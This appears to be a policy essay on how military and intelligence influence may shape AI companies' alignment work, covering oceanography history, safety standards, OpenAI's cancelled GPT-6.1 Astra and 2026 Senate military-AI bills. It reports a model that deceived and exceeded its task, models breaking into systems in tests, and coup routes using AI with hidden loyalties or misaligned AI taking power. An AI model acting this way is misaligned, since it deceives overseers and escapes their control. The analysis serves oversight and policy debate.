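Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, looked for the effects of military money on the research itself. Her 2021 book, *Science on a Mission*, describes how the US Navy paid for most American oceanography during the Cold War. A review by Watkins and Ohnesorge, also titled *Science on a Mission*, sorts her findings into six kinds of influence, from the choice of questions to how scientists later described their own motives.

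The Navy wanted to know about the shape of the sea floor and the water its submarines moved through, and oceanographers learned a great deal about both. It had much less interest in sea life. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives the example of Frederick Aldrich, who in 1965 proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded research submarine, to look for giant squid, which was not the kind of research the Navy prioritized. Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that this neglect of sea life left scientists with little reason to study the harm that the Navy's own technology did to marine animals.

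The Navy also classified much of the data on the sea floor, and only US citizens could get clearance to see it. Oreskes argues that this secrecy delayed acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, because those who had the evidence could not discuss it openly. Some mapmakers got round the rules by publishing blurred versions of their charts.

A patron can leave each scientist free and still affect a whole field by choosing which scientists to support. Some Navy-funded oceanographers defend the Navy's research office by saying that it chose good scientists and let them pick their own topics, and that every patron has to turn down some proposals. Both points are fair, and half of the office's research money in the 1950s went to nonmilitary work, according to Physics Today.

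Physics is an imperfect comparison for AI because defence-related agencies supplied nearly all the money for basic physics, while Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth less than 1% of its revenue. A laboratory with that much other revenue can ignore the Pentagon's research preferences. If security agencies influence alignment research at companies, they probably do it more through secrecy rules, the threat of legal penalties and advice from their former officials than through money.

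Oreskes's work suggests looking at which alignment questions companies study, as well as how many alignment researchers they employ. The number of researchers could rise while companies neglected or classified particular questions, such as how often a model misleads the analysts who use it to choose targets. An agency using the model might prefer to keep such questions out of public view.

She also reports that oceanographers who had taken the Navy's money later played down how far its interests had guided them, sometimes because they shared its view of the Cold War and had never noticed the influence. Watkins and Ohnesorge think this makes scientists' own accounts of their motives unreliable in fields with one dominant patron. An AI researcher who sincerely says that defence work has not affected the research agenda might be wrong too, so records of projects, staff and rejected proposals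 would be better evidence than interviews.

### Whether claims about an arms race lower safety standards

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see alignment as part of the problem with military influence on AI companies, whereas most people who worry about that influence assume that alignment is what the public stands to lose. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced the engineering meaning of safety with a vaguer one, and have used fears of China and of human extinction to get it accepted. They call this "safety revisionism". As a result, they say, the armed forces end up with AI systems that would have failed the tests applied to other military equipment.

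Khlaaf and West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is, and society should then decide through its institutions how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West say that no democratic body has set such a limit for AI, so the companies have set their own.

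They also object to how companies use borrowed terms. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Laboratories have proposed safety cases for the claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying an acceptable level of risk or a particular use. Khlaaf and West compare this with a scale engineers use for safety equipment. The strictest level allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed, and the weakest allows up to one in ten. A language model that got 95% of its answers right would fail one time in 20, which meets only the weakest level.

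Khlaaf and West also argue that in an arms race where the worst outcome is China getting ahead, delaying a system for testing seems more dangerous than using an unreliable one. Their American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for military use. They say that it relied on general tests of what models can do, and that the Pentagon followed it with a new unit for rapid experiments. In the AI Now Institute's summary of the paper, Khlaaf says the companies' push puts "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability".

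#### The Pentagon's own standard

One way to test the argument is against MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, which Khlaaf and West cite as an example of the older approach. Its 2012 edition tells engineers to list the ways a system could cause harm and rate each one by how bad and how likely it is. They should remove each hazard or, if they can't, reduce it. An official must then sign off on any remaining risk. A hazard that could kill someone is in the worst severity category, and the standard's suggested probabilities give the following results.

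| Chance of a fatal accident over the system's life | Level of risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Below 1 in a million | Medium | The programme's manager |

The standard supports Khlaaf and West's main technical point. It concerns a particular hazard in a particular system, which a general benchmark cannot assess. A high score on science questions does not indicate how often a model will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

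The standard gives less support to their claim about thresholds. It sets no absolute limit on risk, since a senior official may accept even a high risk, and no legislature or public body has to agree. For software, it requires more rigorous analysis and testing the more control the program has over something dangerous. It does not require a failure rate, because past data are a poor guide to how often a program will fail. An AI weapon could therefore meet the standard and still be quite likely to kill the wrong people, if the engineers had done the analysis and the right official had accepted the risk.

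To show that arms-race claims have lowered the Pentagon's standards, Khlaaf and West would need a case in which officials skipped this analysis or accepted a risk they would have refused in another weapon. Task Force Lima's methods are a reason to suspect that officials have done so. Khlaaf and West's most disturbing evidence is about Israel's use of error-prone AI to help choose targets in Gaza, but the American standard does not bind the Israeli army.

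Khlaaf and West also treat people who fear extinction and people who want to beat China as roughly one group. Sometimes they are right to. Dario Amodei, who has warned about both extinction and China, co-wrote one of the articles they cite as an example of arms-race thinking. But a year later, despite pressure from the Pentagon, he refused to let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough. Khlaaf and West want companies to make that kind of judgement.

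Their description of loss of control as speculative is out of date, because models from several companies have since broken into real computer systems during tests. An engineer who follows MIL-STD-882 could list such a break-in as a hazard, but would need alignment tests to find out how likely it was. For a military system, hazard analysis and alignment tests are better understood as parts of the same safety work, and a company that gave up either one would be doing less of it.

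### Teams that closed and a model that OpenAI cancelled

The most visible evidence that companies have cut alignment work comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to study how to control AI that is more capable than people. It closed the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left, saying that OpenAI had neglected safety and given computing power and other resources to product teams. OpenAI started a successor team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024. It broke up that team in February 2026 and sent the six members to research and product teams, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu.

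In the same month, several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly, some warning about the risks of AI (Barrett 2026, in *AI safety shake-up*). Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, left OpenAI in July after nine years. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also left that month, and 苗 counts him as the sixth senior safety figure to leave in two years.

Departures like these are a sign of trouble inside a company, but they are weak evidence about how much alignment research gets done. Leike went to Anthropic, where he built a new alignment team, and Andrea Vallone, who had founded a safety research team at OpenAI, joined him there. Anthropic therefore gained some of the expertise that OpenAI lost. A company can also replace the people who leave, and outsiders don't know how many it has replaced.

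The reorganisation is ambiguous too. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a former head of alignment, and said this would bring safety into decisions about models and releases earlier. A researcher inside a product team may have more effect on the product than one in a separate group, but also has a manager with a launch date to meet. Chen also wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals, which made it harder than ever to coordinate safety work.

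The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not launch the model in October as planned, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to finish a task by going beyond what it was supposed to do.

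Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a model that OpenAI expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The decision was easier because the company still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A laboratory that was behind its competitors would have found it harder to do the same.

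Even so, the case counts against the strongest version of the worry about security influence. OpenAI had a former NSA director on its board, a Pentagon contract and a growing staff of former officials, yet it gave up a major release over alignment concerns. Jackson describes the decision as apparently OpenAI's alone, and argues that a private company should not have to make it. That independence suggests that the company's alignment tests still affected its decisions without any official backing them.

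Whether security and alignment conflicted here is less clear. An intelligence agency does not want a model that lies to its users or opens files without permission, so a retired general could have voted against GPT-6.1 Astra as readily as an alignment researcher could. A model that obeyed its government customers perfectly but did badly on some other alignment test, such as one for hiding its abilities, would provide better evidence, but no such case is public.

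Release decisions are also weak evidence of how much effort a company puts into alignment. A company might test its finished models very well and still do hardly any of the research that would help the next one pass. OpenAI had to cancel a model partly because the company's methods had failed to align it.

### Government money for alignment

Governments can also add to alignment research. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project after changing its name, which shows that a security remit does not automatically displace alignment work.

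The fund is small, however. Its £15 million (about $20 million) is roughly 0.14% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of February 2026. Government grants cannot make up for a large cut in alignment work at a frontier laboratory. But they pay for researchers whom no company can reassign to a product, and who can publish results that a company might prefer to withhold.

Oreskes's question also applies to this money. A security institute may prefer to fund research on models that help attackers or escape their developers' control over research on models that subtly mislead ordinary users. Someone could check this by comparing the proposals it accepts with those it rejects.

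### Commercial pressure and security influence

Industry insiders told Axios that the race among laboratories, companies and countries might be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). Executives have reason to mention these races together, because a company that wants to release a model before its competitors can say, perhaps sincerely, that it is keeping America ahead of China.

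The evidence from OpenAI suggests that effort moved away from alignment mainly for commercial reasons. Leike blamed the focus on products, and Chen described shorter release cycles. There is no report that any member of Mission Alignment went to work for the Pentagon. OpenAI closed the superalignment team in May 2024, a month before Nakasone joined the board, so his arrival cannot explain the closure.

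Anthropic is a harder case because it faced commercial and military pressure at the same time. In February 2026, the month Hegseth gave it his ultimatum, it loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), an article on a minor news site, attributes the change to competition. That is plausible, since Hegseth was demanding fewer limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and weaker rules on developing new models would not have met that demand.

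Comparisons between companies would be more convincing than single cases. If laboratories with little defence business cut alignment as much as those with large contracts, defence work is probably not the cause. Defence work probably is the cause if the cuts come soon after a contract or an appointment and the staff move to government projects. What a company leaves out of its publications could also help identify the cause, because a company worried about competitors will hide whatever makes its models better, while one influenced by security agencies will hide whatever might help an enemy, including many failures of its own safeguards.

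Competitors push laboratories to release models sooner, but in the best-documented cases of 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5, the government made them wait. Voss also reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run in August after rating GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities as critical. Delays for security reasons can give alignment researchers more time with a model, unless managers use that time to prepare the next one.

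Security influence may reduce alignment work mainly by making commercial pressure harder to relieve. A laboratory that spends much more on alignment than its competitors risks falling behind, so each has a reason to wait for the others to spend more first. Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to change if laboratories coordinated to slow down. American companies would find it easier to accept such an agreement if Chinese companies were part of it. Officials who see AI chiefly as a contest with China are unlikely to propose one, so the 6% could stay low even if military and intelligence officials never asked a company to cut it.

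## Risks to democratic control and the rules proposed against them

Even a laboratory that worked hard on alignment could help weaken democratic government, because a reliable AI model is useful to whoever controls it. Security agencies could gain power over a technology that nearly everyone uses, without the public seeing what they do with it. Conversely, private companies could gain the power to decide what an elected government may do.

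### State power and company power

Both dangers were visible in the United States in 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA takes the lead in deciding which commercial models need government review, and the public can't read the framework for those reviews. A government that can delay a model and help choose who gets it early has some influence over every newspaper, hospital and political party that wants to use it.

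Anthropic kept two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The limits had some public support, but voters had no say in them. Another company could refuse to serve a president because its executives disliked him, or train a model to give certain agencies worse help. Companies may also take on more of the government's own work. The Senate's draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill, includes a pilot programme in which private firms would gain and keep access to computer networks for US Cyber Command. The Senate Armed Services Committee says service members or cleared civilian Pentagon staff would oversee the firms directly.

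A remedy for one danger can easily make the other worse. If Congress barred AI suppliers from restricting any lawful use of their models, no company could veto a military operation, but nobody outside the government could refuse to help with surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. If Congress instead gave suppliers a firm right to refuse, it would protect a company that objects to spying on Americans, but also one holding out for a higher price during a war.

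Rules that strengthen Congress, the courts or independent testers avoid much of this problem because they give no additional power to the president or the companies. But they are slower and depend on people outside the executive branch finding out what is going on.

### AI and the orders that people might refuse

The most extreme version of both dangers is a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. At present, a coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, the hardliners who tried to take over in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader who could give these jobs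 to AI systems would not have to persuade people to do them.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three routes to such a coup, along with safeguards against them.

| Route | Who could take it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to one leader | A head of government or senior commander | Rules on how governments may use AI, and on what AI may help anyone do |
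| Train AI with a hidden loyalty, so that it passes its tests and acts later | Someone who controls training at an AI company | Audits that look for hidden loyalties |
| Keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design away from everyone else | Company executives or officials | Access for several institutions, and several suppliers for critical systems |

The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a coup needs 20 commanders and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. If AI does enough of the work that only three people have to agree, the chance rises to 73%. Real officers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but copies of one AI model are much more alike, so if one copy would obey an unlawful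 order, nearly all of them probably would.

Civilian control has relied on officers who obey foolish orders but refuse plainly illegal ones, including an order to keep a defeated president in office. Most theories of civilian control, however, treat disobedience as the problem. In Feaver's terms, a machine that always followed orders would be close to an ideal agent, though it would also follow illegal ones. In February 2026, POGO asked Congress to clarify how the military should handle orders that may be unlawful, a process that assumes someone in the chain of command can object.

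The argument holds only if AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers and officials, including physical work, and governments hand over that work before they build in safeguards. The systems must also answer to a few people, and everyone who might resist must lack AI of similar quality. No country's armed forces are close to meeting these conditions, although the Senate's draft NDAA would let the Pentagon set up a single command for robotic and autonomous systems, which could bring more of them under one commander.

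There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is near. Robots need fuel and repairs, democracies buy weapons slowly and through several services, and hundreds of thousands of human soldiers would still be serving. These reasons are less reassuring about later decades, because a plotter would need to automate only enough of the army to hold the capital while everyone else hesitated. Elected leaders have also dismantled democracies without any AI, by packing courts and intimidating opponents. AI would make that easier, since a leader could use it to replace civil servants who stall.

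Another objection, from a LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, is that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it when they are least able to use other people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. The commenter added, with some irony, that if the AI handed power back to the plotters, alignment would seem to be working. Defining alignment as doing what developers and users intend does leave a gap, because a model that faithfully carries out a coup for its user would count as aligned.

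A model could instead learn to refuse unconstitutional orders, much as officers do, but it is hard to decide who should write that rule. A company that wrote it would gain a veto over the government, while the president's appointees could delete their own rule before giving an order it would block. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes this harder, because the judges counted Claude's refusals in the government's favour. A rule that Congress passed openly, and that someone outside both the company and the Pentagon tested, would avoid the worst of these problems. Even then, testers might miss a hidden loyalty, just as they could miss the kind of backdoor Goldwasser and her colleagues described.

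Preparing for an AI-enabled coup requires little sacrifice at this stage, because buying from several suppliers, keeping records of what military AI was told to do and checking AI systems for hidden loyalties also help against ordinary failures and spies. Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 also calls for models from several vendors, though for the sake of speed.

### Rules for former officials and directors

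#### Longer cooling-off periods

Existing law bars the most senior retired officers from lobbying the Pentagon for up to two years after they leave, but generally lets them join a company's board at once. A longer ban would reduce their access, because their former colleagues gradually retire or move on. Covering paid work as well would reduce officers' temptation to favour a future employer while still serving.

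The most developed proposal for a long ban concerns elections. In *Generals & General Elections*, Miller (2020) argues that professional norms and peer pressure will keep failing to stop retired officers from endorsing candidates. She prefers mild legal remedies, such as disclaimers, limits on the use of military titles, and excluding endorsers from events and partnerships with the serving military. If those fail, she suggests that Congress make promotion to flag rank conditional on a promise not to endorse candidates for eight years after retirement, a period that would include two presidential elections.

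Congress could adapt that promise to AI by requiring new generals to agree not to take pay from a frontier laboratory for several years after they leave the military. Officers would know the terms before they accepted promotion, so this would be fairer than a ban imposed as they leave. But it would not cover civilians such as Dan Driscoll and Sasha Baker. It would also deprive laboratories of the expertise they have most reason to want, because someone who left the NSA eight years ago knows much less about how foreign hackers work now. A long wait is also unlikely to change the outlook of someone who spent 30 years in uniform.

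A narrower rule would do less damage. It could bar officials for two years from working for any laboratory whose models they had tested, bought or helped to classify, whatever the size of the contract. Miller's disclaimers would also suit AI companies. A company that announced the appointment of a general could be required to state that the armed forces had not endorsed it. Nobody has tested whether customers or legislators would pay attention to the disclaimer.

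#### Recusal and disclosure

A recusal rule would require a director to leave the room when the board discussed a contract with, or a request from, the director's former agency. A disclosure rule would require the company to publish each director's security clearances, paid advisory work and other continuing ties to government, and to say how often directors had recused themselves. These rules address divided loyalty, and they would also let outsiders answer some simple questions, such as whether Nakasone helped review OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

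A broad recusal rule would exclude experts when they were most useful. The NSA has a part in the review of every covered frontier model, so a former NSA director such as Nakasone might miss most of OpenAI's important release decisions if he stepped aside from all NSA business. A better rule would separate commercial dealings from judgements about danger. Nakasone could advise the committee on what foreign hackers might do with a model but take no part in deciding whether to sell it to the NSA. Disclosure is also limited, because some ties to intelligence agencies are classified and a director may not be allowed to mention them.

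None of the six main Senate bills on military AI from 2026 appears to regulate company directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have already obtained commitments about OpenAI's safety committee, may be more likely than Congress to set such rules.

#### Separate committees for security and alignment

If one board committee handles both theft and misbehaving models, it can spend nearly all its time on theft without anyone deciding that it should. Splitting the work between two committees, each with its own staff and its own power to delay a release, would guarantee that someone had time for alignment. This is the only proposal that directly addresses who sets the agenda, which is the subject of Kohn's test of civilian control.

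Many of the worst problems involve both alignment and containment, however. After the Hugging Face attack, separate alignment and security committees could each have blamed the other's area. Small boards would also have to put the same few people on both committees. A company might get most of the benefit of two committees by keeping one and requiring staff who do not work on security to write a report on alignment before each major release.

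### What the public and Congress can find out

#### Public summaries of classified tests

An agency could keep its test questions secret and still publish how many models it had examined, how many it had classed as covered, which kinds of danger it had looked for, and how long it had asked companies to wait. Journalists and researchers could then raise the alarm, at least about delays that seemed too long and dangers that nobody was testing for. In the letter his office published in June, Senator Budd read the executive order as letting the NSA director decide when developers and researchers may see the agency's assessments. A duty to publish would take part of that decision away from the director.

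The agency would be assessing its own performance, and outsiders could not check its summaries. Auditors with clearances, such as those at GAO, could compare a sample of the summaries with the classified results. Another difficulty is that if only three laboratories release strong models in a quarter and the summary reports one long delay, most people in the industry will know which company was delayed.

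Some officials and researchers think secrecy is safer, and sometimes they are right. Announcing that a model is unusually good at a certain kind of attack would give spies a reason to steal it. For the same reason, it is hard to fault the laboratories for saying so little about their cryptography discoveries. On similar grounds, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill on military AI would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some high-consequence AI systems when immediate disclosure could endanger national security.

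There is a strong argument for keeping the details of an unrepaired flaw secret, but a much weaker one for withholding counts, deadlines and the rules of a review process, which would help an attacker very little. Secrecy could also expire. For example, an agency might have to publish a result after a year unless it told Congress in writing why the danger remained.

#### Reports to Congress

Members of Congress can read classified reports, so reporting to them avoids much of the conflict between secrecy and oversight. They have already asked for several reports on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the main provisions of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which passed in December 2025.

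| Provision | What the Pentagon must do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1061 | Tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons, and explain why | The notice comes after the decision |
| Section 1533 | Write a common method for assessing AI models by June 2027, and assess its major systems by January 2028 | "Major" means at least 500 users a year, and systems still in research do not count |
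| Section 1535 | Form a committee of senior officials on advanced AI, which reports by 31 January 2027 | No staff or budget of its own |

Section 1061 allows 30 days to notify Congress of a waiver, which is long by the standards of recent wars. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets hit by American and Israeli forces in 40 days of strikes on Iran. At that pace, forces could hit almost 13,000 targets before a notice was due. Nobody has reported a waiver in that war, but Congress would have learned of one too late to do much about it.

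The notices also depend on rules that the Pentagon writes for itself. Its Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Trump told the Pentagon in a June memorandum to rewrite that directive. If the new version requires less, commanders will need fewer waivers and Congress will get fewer notices. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but Congress does not have to approve the change.

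Section 1533's threshold of 500 users, which seems a sensible way to save work, exempts what Davidson and his colleagues worry about most, a very powerful system that only a few people can use. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar criticism without mentioning coups, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess such systems.

The committee on advanced AI has a promising task, which includes proposing ways to keep humans in control of decisions and prevent misuse. It only has to meet once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due. The deadline for forming it was 1 April 2026, but at the end of June no public document showed that it existed. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in writing for a briefing. Persistent questions from even one or two members of Congress can keep a committee like this going. They may need to ask, because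 Hegseth wrote in his January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### A civilian testing body with its own statute

Commerce secretaries gave CAISI its present form, so officials could change its purpose, leadership and publishing without a vote in Congress. A statute could define its tasks, give it a budget line and a director with a fixed term, and require it to publish or give a reason for not doing so. Congress could also require CAISI to test for deception and loss of control, which the classified hacking benchmark does not cover. The NSA would still contribute its knowledge of hacking.

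A civilian body could still be secretive, as the Atomic Energy Commission was. A president would probably choose its director, and Congress could underfund it. Laboratories could also capture it, because they pay far more than the government and employ most of the people qualified to run such a body.

Congress would have to decide whether the body could stop a release. That power would amount to licensing, and a president might use it against a company he disliked. Without it, a company could ignore a bad result. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the finding and require the company to answer it publicly before release. The body's influence would then depend on how convincing its work was. None of the Senate's six main bills on military AI would create anything like this, since they concern the Pentagon's use of AI, not the testing of commercial models. Budd's letter supporting CAISI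 did not propose a law either.

### Limits in law instead of contracts

Anthropic's two limits bound the Pentagon only while the contract lasted, and the Pentagon could replace Anthropic with a supplier that asked for fewer restrictions. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it used. It would also answer the strongest objection to Anthropic's position, because elected lawmakers would have set the limit.

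Some people think no new law is necessary, and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" implies the same view. The Constitution already restricts searches of Americans, and the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians. Congress controls the money, judges can block illegal orders, as Judge Lin did, and voters can replace a president. New rules might also go out of date or restrict commanders too much. A senior defence official told Reuters that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions", according to the radio station WCBM.

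Existing law protects well against abuses that legislators foresaw and that the public can see. It is weaker where officials can rewrite the rule themselves, as with Directive 3000.09, or where AI makes it easy to combine personal data that the government already holds legally. Elections are a poor check on a framework that voters cannot read. These weaknesses make a convincing case for some legislation, but not necessarily for the present bills.

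#### The bills of 2026

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills. Most of their sponsors are Democrats, but the Republican Tom Cotton co-sponsored one, and the committee's Republican majority accepted much of the Democrats' language into the NDAA.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main idea | Place in the Senate's draft NDAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Review and test weapons before use | Basis of the main section |
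| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Design weapons so that people can understand and stop them | Large parts included |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Study whether AI erodes soldiers' skills | Included |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Ban three uses | Same three bans, without her waiver |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Oversee risky systems throughout their use | Leaves out her ban on AI in nuclear targeting |
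| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Make a named commander answer for each attack | A similar rule on the chain of command |

The three bans cover decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office justifies them by arguing that some command decisions are too consequential for machines, however well the machines perform. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Gillibrand's bill has similar aims.

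Slotkin's version would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, if the weapon made no more errors than a trained person. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* quotes two critics of waivers. John Ramming Chappell, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, would rather make Congress vote to allow a system than let the president set a ban aside. Michael Klare, who writes on arms control, thought the exceptions in two of the bills were strict but conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". The Senate committee therefore improved on Slotkin's version by dropping the waiver.

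In other ways the draft is weaker than the contract terms that Anthropic defended. Liang notes that its limits on domestic surveillance are vaguer than those in the other Democratic bills. "Appropriate human judgment" does not require a person to approve each shot. Basumallik and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that, under the Pentagon's directive, a person may assess the surroundings and release a weapon that then operates by itself. The Senate draft adds that commanders must be able to supervise the weapon and stop it. Anthropic had ruled out AI that kills without a human decision, and lawyers could dispute whether releasing the weapon counts as such a decision.

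The requirement may fail in practice if forces select targets too quickly. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person reviewing them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten people dividing the work would have had about 14 minutes. None of the bills limits the pace of attacks or specifies how much time a reviewer needs. The bans also don't cover software that recommends targets to people, and the armed forces now use AI mostly in this way. The draft requires reviews and tests of such software, but Liang points out that the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds the budget of the office that would run many of the tests.

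Enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation. The Senate draft would create a central record of failures and near misses, but the Pentagon would keep it. Schiff's bill would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. The committee's summary of the Senate draft mentions only a study of whistleblower protections and a review of the Pentagon's nondisclosure agreements. Suppliers are badly placed to report violations. Anthropic, for example, could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude Gov.

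The House version would leave most of the details to the Pentagon. Section 1524, which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed, would require the department to update its directive to cover AI that recommends or influences the use of force. That would include the target-selection software that the Senate's bans omit, but the department writes the directive and can change it again. Section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities.

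#### Where the bills stand

None of these limits was law by mid-November 2026. The Senate committee approved its draft in June by 18 votes to 9 (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Mark Kelly, who had written parts of the AI text, voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212.

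By September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a joint text, and POGO expected the Senate might simply use its committee's draft. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). According to Ruebner's *Congress Might Sneakily Use Lame Duck...* (2026), the bill remained unfinished on 13 November. Ruebner wanted Democrats to block its provisions on cooperation with Israel.

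Kelly's vote and Ruebner's article show the drawback of putting AI rules in a bill this large, because people who support the rules may have good reasons to oppose the rest. The advantage is that Congress passes a defence bill every year, while most bills on a single subject fail. Just Security wrote in July that at least some of the safeguards were highly likely to become law. The bans are the least certain, since only the Senate draft contains all three. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse.
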